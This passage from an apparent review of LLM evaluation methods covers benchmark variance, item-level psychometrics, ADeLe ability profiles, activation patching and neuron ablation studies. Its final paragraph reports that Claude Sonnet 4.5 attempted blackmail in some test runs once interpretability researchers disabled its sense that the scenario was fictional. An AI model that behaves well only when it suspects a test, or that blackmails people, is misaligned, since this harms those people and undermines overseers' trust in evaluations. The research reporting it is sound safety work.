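Lowering the temperature also changes the probability that the researcher wanted to measure, from .70 to .94 in the example. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an early guide to the statistics of benchmark scores, advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance and recommends drawing several answers to each question or using the model's next-token probabilities. If the answer is a single token, a researcher can read the .70 directly from those probabilities without repeating the question. If the model writes out its working first, its chance of success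 depends on all the workings it might write, and repeated sampling is usually the only practical way to estimate that chance.

Researchers can also repeat an item by rewording it or reordering its answer options. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, cite several studies in which such changes altered models' rankings on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, even though the questions kept their meaning.

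The test can give opposite results depending on how the researcher repeats an item. Suppose the temperature is zero, an item has ten wordings, and each of 100 models solves it under seven of them. Suppose also that the failures are spread evenly across the wordings, so that each wording works for 70 models. If the researcher always uses the same wording, 70 models succeed every time and 30 never do, and the whole variance of 0.21 lies between models. If the researcher draws a wording at random for each try, the same models with the same weights each succeed 70 per cent of the time, and the whole variance lies within models.

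If the examinee is defined to include a fixed prompt, as it was for model A, then rewording the prompt creates a new examinee. Only new samples from the same prompt repeat the test on that examinee. To estimate how reliably A's weights solve the pencil problem across the ways users might phrase it, a researcher should choose the wordings at random.

The wordings would still have to be versions of one test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires them to keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring, so adding an instruction to reason step by step would make a different test. Reordering the answer options seems to meet this requirement, but a model that tends to choose the first option will succeed more often when the right answer is there. Researchers who average over the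 orders count this tendency as within-model variation, but they may mistake it for a difference in knowledge if they use only one order.

### Measured splits

No published study seems to have run the full test, with repeated answers from models of equal ability and a separate analysis of each item. Several studies have collected repeated answers for other purposes, mostly to estimate the uncertainty in a benchmark score.

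Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems. A model with a 70 per cent chance of passing a problem would get the same result in all five runs only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), so most of the success probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1. For the median model, differences among problems accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance in results, and differences among runs accounted for the rest.

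That 74 per cent compares one model's results on different problems, so it is not the between-model part. If the same problems were easy or hard for every model, the probabilities could all be extreme without any difference between models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has few problems of medium difficulty. They have published the individual results, so someone could calculate the covariance for each problem, but with only 16 models, there would be few of equal ability to compare.

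*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) comes closer to the test, because its data allow comparisons between two models on the same question. Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores comes partly from sampling the answers and partly from variation across questions in the gap between the models' success probabilities. The standard error from the varying gap was typically less than half the standard error from sampling, which means its variance was less than a quarter as large.

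For two models with equal accuracy, this ratio also estimates the ratio of between-model to within-model variance, averaged over the questions. The squared gap between two randomly chosen models averages twice the variance of p, and the sampling variance of their difference is the sum of their two within-model variances, so the factors of two cancel. The between-model variance would then be less than a fifth of the total, close to the split of 0.17 and 0.04 in the table above. Local homogeneity therefore seems a reasonable approximation on this benchmark, though not exactly true.

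This estimate is indirect. Wang compared models with similar scores, which need not have the same θ, and an average over questions can hide sharp differences between two models on some of them. Some pairs may also be similar because one developer trained both. The result also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about the behaviour of short programs, Wang found that sampling was the larger source of uncertainty at temperature 0.8 and differences across questions were the larger source at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A lower temperature would have this effect if it pushed each model's success probabilities towards 0 or 1.

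Answers from the same model also vary substantially on open-ended tasks. Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, collected 12,000 answers to a request for alternative uses of plastic bottles. Variation among answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 10.56 to 33.70 per cent of the total variance. They warn that this variation includes the effects of server load and of changes to the provider's model version, as well as the randomness of sampling. Researchers can avoid unannounced version changes by running a model with public weights on their own computers.

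### Items that behave differently across model families

Comparisons between groups of models can also test local homogeneity, and they need only one answer per model. An item shows differential item functioning if examinees with the same ability but from different groups have different chances of solving it. One reason to expect this among language models comes from *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which points out that extra training on legal questions would improve a model's answers to them, but that it would be absurd to say its general intelligence had risen. The groups need not be known in advance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests using statistical models to look for hidden groups in the scores.

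Comparing groups and repeating questions can detect different failures. Suppose again that half the models succeed 90 per cent of the time and half succeed 50 per cent of the time. If one developer made all the better models and another made the rest, comparing the two families will reveal the difference. If each family contains equal numbers of both kinds, both families will succeed 70 per cent of the time, and only repeated answers from the same model will reveal the difference between models.

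Paquin and Jain looked for such items in the answers of 1,000 openly available models to the 14,042 questions in MMLU. They sorted the models into ten levels of ability and, within each level, compared other families' odds of a right answer with the Llama family's. By the standard classification, the difference was moderate or large on 42.9 per cent of items for Mixtral models, 44.9 per cent for Solar and 30.2 per cent for Yi. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so some of these differences may be peculiarities of a few base models. Matching models on a single ability can also produce such differences if the families vary in more than one.

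Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, deal with both problems more carefully. Their statistical model allows for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, before it estimates the effect of model family on each item. The effect is a change in the log odds of a right answer, so an effect of 0.5 would raise a .70 chance to .79. They also split the language models into two halves, keeping all models uploaded by the same account in the same half, and estimate the effects separately in each.

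The effects in the two halves correlated positively on all five benchmarks, so they are not just noise. Zheng and Yang then rescored the models using only the half of the items with the smallest family effects. The table shows how often this reversed the order of two models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, they repeated the rescoring with random halves of the items, matched for subject and difficulty.

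| Benchmark | Correlation of family effects between the two halves | Reversals, items with small family effects | Reversals, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .41 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | .59 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | .50 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | .31 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | .47 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed, and no family gained on every benchmark. On the four benchmarks with extra reversals, models from the same family also changed places more often than with random items, though the increase was smaller, so family differences explain only part of the effect. These results are good evidence against exact local homogeneity, at least for the measurement models that Zheng and Yang fitted. They matter most when two models' scores are close, and much less for a gap as large as the ten points between A and B.

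Zheng and Yang do not claim that belonging to a family causes the differences. They inferred families from the models' names, and a family's members may share an architecture, training data and fine-tuning practices. They also had two language models label the content of 250 items with large family effects and 250 similar items without them, but no type of content reliably distinguished the two sets. They acknowledge that their adjustment may have missed some differences in ability.

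### Why a stable probability is not a cause

If repeated sampling showed that A solves the pencil problem on 70 per cent of tries, and that every other model with A's θ does the same, local homogeneity would hold for that item, and the .70 would describe A itself as well as the group. The figure would still only summarise how often A succeeds, and another model could succeed as often through a different process.

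A successful try differed from a failed one because of the random numbers that picked the tokens, not because of A's θ. Reusing the numbers from the successful try should produce the right answer again. To learn why A's probability of answering correctly is .70 rather than .30, a researcher would have to change something all the tries share, such as the prompt or a component inside A, and measure the probability again.

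## Variation across items within one model

Model A may solve the pencil problem and fail another because the second is harder, but "harder" has two meanings. An item is hard across a collection of models if few of them solve it, and hard for a single model if its features lower that model's chance of a right answer. A question about a fact that appeared in only a few models' training text will be hard across the collection, but a model that has learned the fact may answer it every time. Adding a second step to a problem might halve A's chance of solving it and make no difference to most other models.

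In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson drew a related distinction between two aspects of validity. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that examinees use to answer items. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores correlate with other measures across examinees. A process can be part of construct representation without affecting nomothetic span. For example, every model has to read a GSM8K problem to solve it, but if all the models in a collection read equally well, reading contributes nothing to the correlations among their scores. The general factors found across many models are evidence about nomothetic span. Researchers usually study construct representation by examining how the features of items affect the answers.

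### Difficulty as a sum of item features

In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which grew out of the idea that an item's difficulty depends on the mental operations it requires. It keeps the Rasch curve but replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum:

b_i = w_i1 η_1 + w_i2 η_2 + …

Here w_i1 records whether (or how many times) item i requires the first operation, and η_1 is how much this operation adds to the difficulty.

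Anderson and colleagues (2022) applied the model to arithmetic with numbers up to 100. Their item features included whether the calculation crosses a ten and how many digits the second number has. Suppose crossing a ten adds 1 to the difficulty and a two-digit second number adds 0.5.

| Item | Crosses a ten | Two-digit second number | Difficulty | Chance of success if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
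| 23 + 4 | No | No | 0 | 82% |
| 27 + 5 | Yes | No | 1 | 62% |
| 27 + 15 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 50% |

The model also predicts that 23 + 14 has a difficulty of 0.5 and that an examinee with this θ has a 73 per cent chance of solving it, even if nobody has attempted it yet. An ordinary Rasch model cannot estimate an item's difficulty without answers to that item. A very different success rate on 23 + 14 would be evidence that the effects of the two features on difficulty do not simply add together.

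Fischer's model still describes a population. Researchers estimate the η values from many examinees and assume that they are the same for all of them, which is another form of local homogeneity. They can also estimate the values for A alone, without using any other model's answers. If A solves 95 per cent of additions that do not cross a ten and 90 per cent of otherwise similar ones that do, crossing a ten lowers A's log odds of success by about 0.75. Estimating the values this way is rarely practical with a person, who would get tired or improve with practice.

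### Profiling one model

A single difficulty score can't show which ability a model lacks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with measurement layouts, which are statistical models that link a system's chance of success on each item to several abilities and to the item's demands on them. Researchers then infer the system's abilities from its pattern of successes and failures.

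An agent in a simulated world might fail to fetch a reward that has rolled behind a wall. It may lack object permanence (the understanding that hidden things still exist), or it may be unable to get round walls. Suppose it has each ability with probability one half, independently, and succeeds only if it has both. After the failure, the probability that it lacks object permanence is two-thirds. If it then fetches the reward from behind an identical but transparent wall, it can evidently get round walls, so it must lack object permanence. Real measurement layouts allow for degrees of ability and for luck, so they give a range of plausible values for each ability.

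Measurement layouts need experts to build the statistical model and annotate the items, which limits their use. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model do the annotation. Their method is called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

The first step is to rate every item on 18 demands, each from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven demands are on abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are on areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed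 on a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with that consensus was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The second step is to plot a model's success against one demand. Few items make only one demand, so Zhou and colleagues kept the items on which no other demand was rated higher. For knowledge of natural science, this left about 3,785 items. They calculated the share that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered correctly at each level of this demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results.

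The third step is to find the level at which the curve passes 50 per cent. For this model it was 4.3, which is the model's ability on that scale. Repeating the procedure for all 18 demands gives an ability profile.

Llama's accuracy on those items was 62 per cent. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of items there. Testing other models would not change the 4.3 either, so Borsboom's second way of lowering John's g, by changing the rest of the population, has no counterpart here.

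The scale does refer to a population of people, however. In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) place an item at level *l* if a sample of 10^*l* people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who answers it correctly. At level 3, about 3 people in every 1,000 could answer the item. An ability of 4.3 doesn't show whether Llama solves half the items at that level every time or solves each of them on half its tries. Telling which is true would require repeated answers to each item.

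Across the 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better on understanding people's beliefs and intentions, although only about 300 items tested this.

### Predicting single answers

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer an item correctly. They evaluated the predictions with the AUROC, the probability that the forest gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

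| Information used for the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 ratings for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The item's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

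The ratings did as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on new benchmarks, which is good evidence that they capture features that matter across many kinds of item. But a single rating of overall difficulty achieved about four-fifths of their improvement over chance on the new benchmarks. A model's success there depends largely on how hard an item is overall, and modestly on its particular mix of demands.

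These predictions also support the ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the random forest does not use the ability scores. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles separately with a formula that compares each of a model's abilities with the item's demands. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were right. Predicting success on every item would be right 71 per cent of the time for GPT-4o but would give an AUROC of only 0.5.

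GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested, but that seems to have made little difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, the three averages for all 19 ratings were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74.

A shortage of very hard items is a more serious limit. The strongest model, o1, answered 84 per cent of the items correctly, and the best models still solved many of those at level 5. Some of their estimated abilities were therefore above 5, where there are almost no items. These estimates depend on the assumption that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, and the fitting procedure gives this assumed point half of the total weight. Models released since then would be even harder to place. The items are also all text, and few test spatial reasoning or social understanding.

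### Changing one feature of an item

Zhou and colleagues claim that ADeLe allows causal explanation. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 meets an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail and explain that its second ability is too low. Part of this explanation only restates the data, since an ability of 2 means that the system fails more than half of the items above level 2. The explanation also implies a causal claim, that the system would be more likely to succeed if someone lowered the second demand and changed nothing else about the item.

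ADeLe's items come from existing benchmarks, where demands tend to rise together, so they are weak evidence for that implication. A might solve 90 per cent of items at level 2 of logical reasoning, 60 per cent at level 3 and 20 per cent at level 4, while the amount of science an item requires makes no difference to A. If every item has the same rating for science as for logic, A's curves for the two demands will be identical, and the profile will show a limit on A's scientific knowledge that does not exist. Keeping only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured doesn't help, because items with tied ratings are still included.

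Real demands do not overlap this completely, but two pairs correlate above 0.8 in the ADeLe items. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on such correlations. Among the items on which spatial reasoning was the highest or joint highest demand, those with higher spatial ratings were not harder for the models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this unexpected result to having few items that make spatial demands.

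An experimenter can avoid the confounding by writing items in pairs that differ in one feature. One version of the pencil problem might ask for the cost of 4 pencils at 12 pence each, and the other might price them at 17 pence each, which requires carrying a digit. If, over many such pairs, A solves 95 per cent of the versions without a carry and 85 per cent of those with one, then requiring a carry lowers A's success rate on these problems by 10 percentage points. Because the experimenter intervenes on the input, the result supports a causal claim about A without reference to other models or to θ.

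Some studies of language models have used this kind of design. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg varied the length of the input while keeping the reasoning task the same. Zhou and colleagues cite that experiment to support their view that adding material to an item makes it harder, which can lead researchers to underestimate a model's abilities. Zhu and colleagues paraphrased problems or added context or answer options, changes that Zhou and colleagues compare to raising the demands on verbal comprehension and attention.

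A simple change to a problem can alter several of its demands. An irrelevant sentence about the colour of the pencils makes it harder to pick out the relevant information, but it also makes the problem longer and less like anything in A's training text. To separate these effects, the experimenter could add a sentence of the same length that repeats a relevant fact in unfamiliar words. If A's success rate falls only with the irrelevant sentence, length and unfamiliarity are unlikely to be the reason.

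Controlled changes to an item can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. A model that gets 95 per cent of simple additions right, with independent errors, will get all ten in a set right only about 60 per cent of the time. A model that knows the answers to 60 per cent of questions and guesses the rest will score 70 per cent with four options per question and 64 per cent with ten. Someone who compared only those two scores might conclude that the ten-option test required more knowledge.

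### Equal profiles from different processes

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later paper that uses the ADeLe items, defines demands as what "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly. A high rating for logical reasoning therefore describes what the item requires of a competent solver, but a particular model may reach the right answer in another way. Embretson's concept of construct representation concerns how the examinee actually reaches the answer.

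*Causal Interpretations and the Interpretation of Causal Mechanisms in Measurement* (Torres Irribarra and Maul, 2017) uses toxicity to illustrate the gap. Toxicologists often measure how poisonous a substance is by the dose that kills half of those exposed to it, much as Zhou and colleagues measure ability by the level at which a model fails half the items. Two poisons can have the same lethal dose but kill in different ways. Torres Irribarra and Maul call an attribute functional if it is defined by what it does, and mechanistic if its definition also includes how it does it. A functional attribute supports the claim that the poison caused the death, but not a claim about how.

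ADeLe's abilities are functional in this sense. Two models with an ability of 4.3 in natural science fail at about the same level of difficulty, but one may rely on general principles and the other on recall. The atypicality rating is meant to capture the effect of recall, but each item has the same rating for every model, even though the models may have trained on different text.

Changing the items can reveal some of these differences. If the numbers in the pencil problem change, a model that memorised the answer should start to fail, while one that multiplies should not. But two models that multiply by different methods might respond the same way to every change researchers try. To find out which method A uses, researchers would have to look at or change what happens inside A between the question and the answer.

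## Causal interventions on the internals of one model

A language model computes its answer in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and neurons, each of which computes a single number. The layer adds their results to the activations it received and passes the sum to the next layer. Anyone with access to the weights can record an activation, replace it with another value and let the rest of the computation run. They can therefore intervene between the question and the answer, which is rarely possible with a person.

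### Activation patching on one item

Suppose model A has to give the cost of 4 pencils at 12 pence each and writes the answer as a single token. Activation patching takes three runs.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher gives A the problem and records its activations. The right answer is 48.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the price to 17 pence, so the right answer becomes 68. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.
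3. **Patched run.** A processes the 17-pence problem again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the one from the clean run. A computes everything after that point from the replaced value.

The usual score is the logit difference, which here is the natural logarithm of the probability of "48" divided by the probability of "68". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, which makes 48 about 20 times as probable as 68. Suppose it is −2 in the corrupted run, which makes 68 about 7 times as probable as 48, and 1 in the patched run. Then

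recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

Restoring this one head's output therefore recovers 60 per cent of the difference the price made to the score. Zero per cent would mean that restoring it changed nothing, and 100 per cent would mean that it fully restored the clean score.

The recovered share reflects only what differs between the two prompts. If a component registers that the problem calls for multiplication, its activation will be the same in both runs, so swapping it will change nothing, even if A could not answer without it. A high share also doesn't show that a component does the multiplying. Restoring the price at the start of the computation, before A has calculated anything, would recover everything.

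The shares of different components don't have to add up to 1. If two heads both carry the price and either is enough, restoring either one recovers the whole difference. If the model needs both, restoring one alone recovers nothing. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also patching from the corrupted run into the clean one. Corrupting one head leaves the right answer intact in the first case but not in the second.

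### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They traced how an occupation named in a prompt, such as "nurse", affects whether the model continues with "he" or "she".

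In the pencil example, let Y(x, m) be the logit difference when the price in the prompt is x and the head has the activation it would have if the price were m.

| Effect of changing the price from 12 to 17 | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(17, 17) − Y(12, 12) | −2 − 3 = −5 |
| Direct | Y(17, 12) − Y(12, 12) | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Indirect, through the head | Y(12, 17) − Y(12, 12) | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 |

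The direct effect comes from the patched run above, where the prompt changed and the head's output did not. The recovered share is 1 minus the direct effect divided by the total effect, or 1 − 2/5. The indirect effect requires a further run that combines the 12-pence prompt with the head's activation from the 17-pence prompt. The table is based on an assumed result of 0.5 for this run.

The direct and indirect effects add up to −4.5 rather than −5 because the head's contribution depends on the state of the rest of the network. "Direct" here means only that an effect bypasses this head, and the effect may still pass through thousands of other components.

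### Testing a proposed algorithm

A recovered share shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts addressed this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with what they call interchange interventions.

The researcher begins with a simple algorithm that model A might be following. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 4 pencils at 12 pence each and a rubber at 5 pence. A might compute a subtotal of 48 for the pencils and then add 5 to get 53. The researcher guesses which activations hold the subtotal. In a second problem, 2 pencils cost 30 pence each and the rubber costs 9 pence, so the subtotal is 60 and the answer is 69. The researcher copies those activations from A's run on the second problem into its run on the first. If the guess is right, A should output 65 (60 + 5), which is not the correct answer to either problem.

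If the algorithm correctly predicts A's answers over many such pairs, it is a causal abstraction of A for that kind of problem. This test can distinguish two models with identical scores, because a model that had memorised the answers would not be expected to produce 65.

A failed test is less informative, because the researcher may have guessed the wrong activations or the wrong algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), describes a small model that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The model used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

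### From one answer to a capability

Interventions on a single model can support causal claims of quite different breadth.

| Claim about model A | Evidence needed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This head helped to produce the answer about the pencils | Patching on that problem | Whether the head matters for any other problem |
| Over a set of pencil problems, restoring this head recovers 30 per cent of the difference on average | Patching on many problems from the set | Which problems depend on it, and whether other kinds of problem do |
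| This head is part of A's capability for multi-step mathematical reasoning | Effects on varied new tasks that need the capability, with little effect on tasks that do not | Whether the head serves some other function that those tasks share |

Like an average effect over many models, an average recovered share of 0.3 does not establish what happened in a single case. The share could be 0.6 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, including the one about the pencils.

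The claim about a capability needs the most evidence. The researcher has to test the component on items that weren't used to choose it, since otherwise the choice partly guarantees the result. The researcher also has to compare the effect of damaging it with the effect of damaging other components of the same size, because damage to any part of a model may make it worse at everything. But none of the three claims requires comparing A with other models, which is the main difference between them and anything factor analysis can show.

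### Units for language, reasoning and social understanding

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences with its activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same materials on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. They counted each number in a layer's output as a unit, so a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences, then ablated the top 0.125 to 1 per cent. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, with three different draws per model.

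Ablating language units severely damaged the models' language performance. Ten models averaged 73 per cent over three language benchmarks before ablation and 61 per cent without the top 0.125 per cent of language units. The random ablation of the same size left the average at 73 per cent. With 1 per cent of the language units ablated, several models were close to guessing on BLiMP, a benchmark in which models choose the better of two sentences. Mistral-7B had completed "The quick brown fox" in the usual way before ablation, but afterwards it mostly repeated the word "fool".

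AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for reasoning and social units in ten models trained to follow instructions. To find the reasoning units, they compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. To find the social units, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of mathematics questions, and the social units on ToMi, which asks where characters in a story will look for an object. The table gives averages over the ten models in each experiment, calculated from the models' individual scores.

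| Units ablated (1 per cent) | Test | Score before | Score without selected units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Three language benchmarks | 73.3% | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Reasoning | MATH, four options | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Social | ToMi, false-belief questions | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised reasoning units in three of the ten models and specialised social units in four. These counts may be too high. On MATH, ablating the reasoning units did more harm than ablating random units in six models and less harm in four, which is close to what chance would produce. The clearest exception is Phi-3.5-Mini, whose score fell from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent without its reasoning units but rose slightly, to 41.6, when random units were ablated instead. Results from the same model also show why the random control matters, since its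 score on false-belief questions fell from 51 to 18 per cent without its social units and by exactly as much without random ones.

A larger follow-up by an overlapping team, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had more negative results. The team tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the most active 1 per cent of units, the least active 1 per cent or a random 1 per cent. Zeroing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six benchmarks, and on MATH, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing the units selected with arithmetic also harmed social reasoning more than zeroing those selected with social stories.

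These failures are stronger evidence against the method of selecting units than against the existence of reasoning mechanisms. A unit can be more active during hard arithmetic without affecting the answer, so observing its activity doesn't establish what would happen if we changed it. The successful experiment on language units shows that they are necessary for processing text, but not that their role is confined to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units can't understand the question, and so can't do any task posed in words.

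### Selecting neurons by their estimated effects

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their likely effect on the answer instead. They built pairs of problems like the two pencil problems, for 46 tasks in four domains. The domains were language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Patching every neuron separately would take too many runs, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

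score of a neuron = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 on the original problem and 0.4 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A neuron that responds to the change in the problem without influencing the answer gets a score near zero.

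For each task in each of six models, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

They then tested the neurons directly. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the neurons selected for a different task with the activations those neurons would have on the alternative version of the current problem. Accuracy started at 81 to 85 per cent and fell by the following numbers of percentage points.

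| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that parts of a model serve something as broad as formal reasoning. The neurons were selected using one task and the losses appeared on others, so the selection alone does not explain the result. Shared vocabulary alone does not explain it either, since the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in GPT-2, an old model that performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. The result for social reasoning is weaker because its difference between domains was not statistically significant.

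However, the size of the losses depends heavily on the intervention. Activations from the alternative problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer. Replacing the activations with average values instead removes information without supplying false information. When Han and colleagues did this in one model, the losses were only 1.8 to 8.0 points within a domain and about 0.6 points in other domains. So the separation remained, but the model could do most of the tasks without these neurons.

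Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic in slightly different formats, and the scores come from the last position before the answer. Some of the "formal reasoning" neurons may therefore help write down numbers rather than calculate them. Like any patching method, this one cannot detect a component that works the same way on both versions of a problem. For example, a component that kept the instructions available during every task would be as general as anything in the model but would score close to zero.

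In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues took a similar approach to a narrower ability, English grammar. They located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical features in seven models, and found that the models' performance causally depends on these units. They also found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, use the same units.

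### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies broad abilities by looking for the concepts that a model is ready to express at each point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to express them. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the method in *No Space Like J-Space*. For each layer, the Jacobian lens estimates how changes in the activations affect the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This gives a pattern of activations for each word. The J-space consists of the states that a small number of these patterns can combine to form, and typically about 25 concepts are active in it at once.

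One kind of intervention replaces a single concept. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6 on a question about how many legs an animal has. This is close to an interchange intervention. If Claude first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs, the swap should produce 6. In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

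A much broader intervention suppresses the entire J-space. According to The Decoder, Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentences and answered simple factual questions, but could no longer make multi-step inferences, summarise or compose rhymes. Given a Spanish passage, it continued in good Spanish but identified the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez.

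The split between tasks that survived the removal of J-space activity and tasks that failed is the closest any of these experiments comes to identifying a mechanism for multi-step reasoning in general. An alternative explanation is that harder tasks are easier to disrupt, in which case removing an equal amount of activity outside the J-space should have similar effects. Two observations count against this. Anthropic reports that J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than the model's other representations, and Mowshowitz reports that swaps outside the J-space usually left the output unchanged.

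The lens selects patterns by their effect on words, so a model will almost certainly be able to name a concept that someone inserts using those patterns. The loss of multi-step inference is more surprising because the selection method doesn't guarantee it in the same way. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticises the J-space as a way of tracking consciousness, and argues that experiments of this kind are very hard to control properly. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and the effects on Claude's answers don't depend on one. But the concern about controls applies to those effects too, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because its weights are secret.

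In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail, concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" were active while the model processed the scenario. When the researchers disabled these concepts, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising that the scenario was invented, so the score was affected by something unrelated to the attribute the test is meant to measure.

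### Why one intervention can change several things

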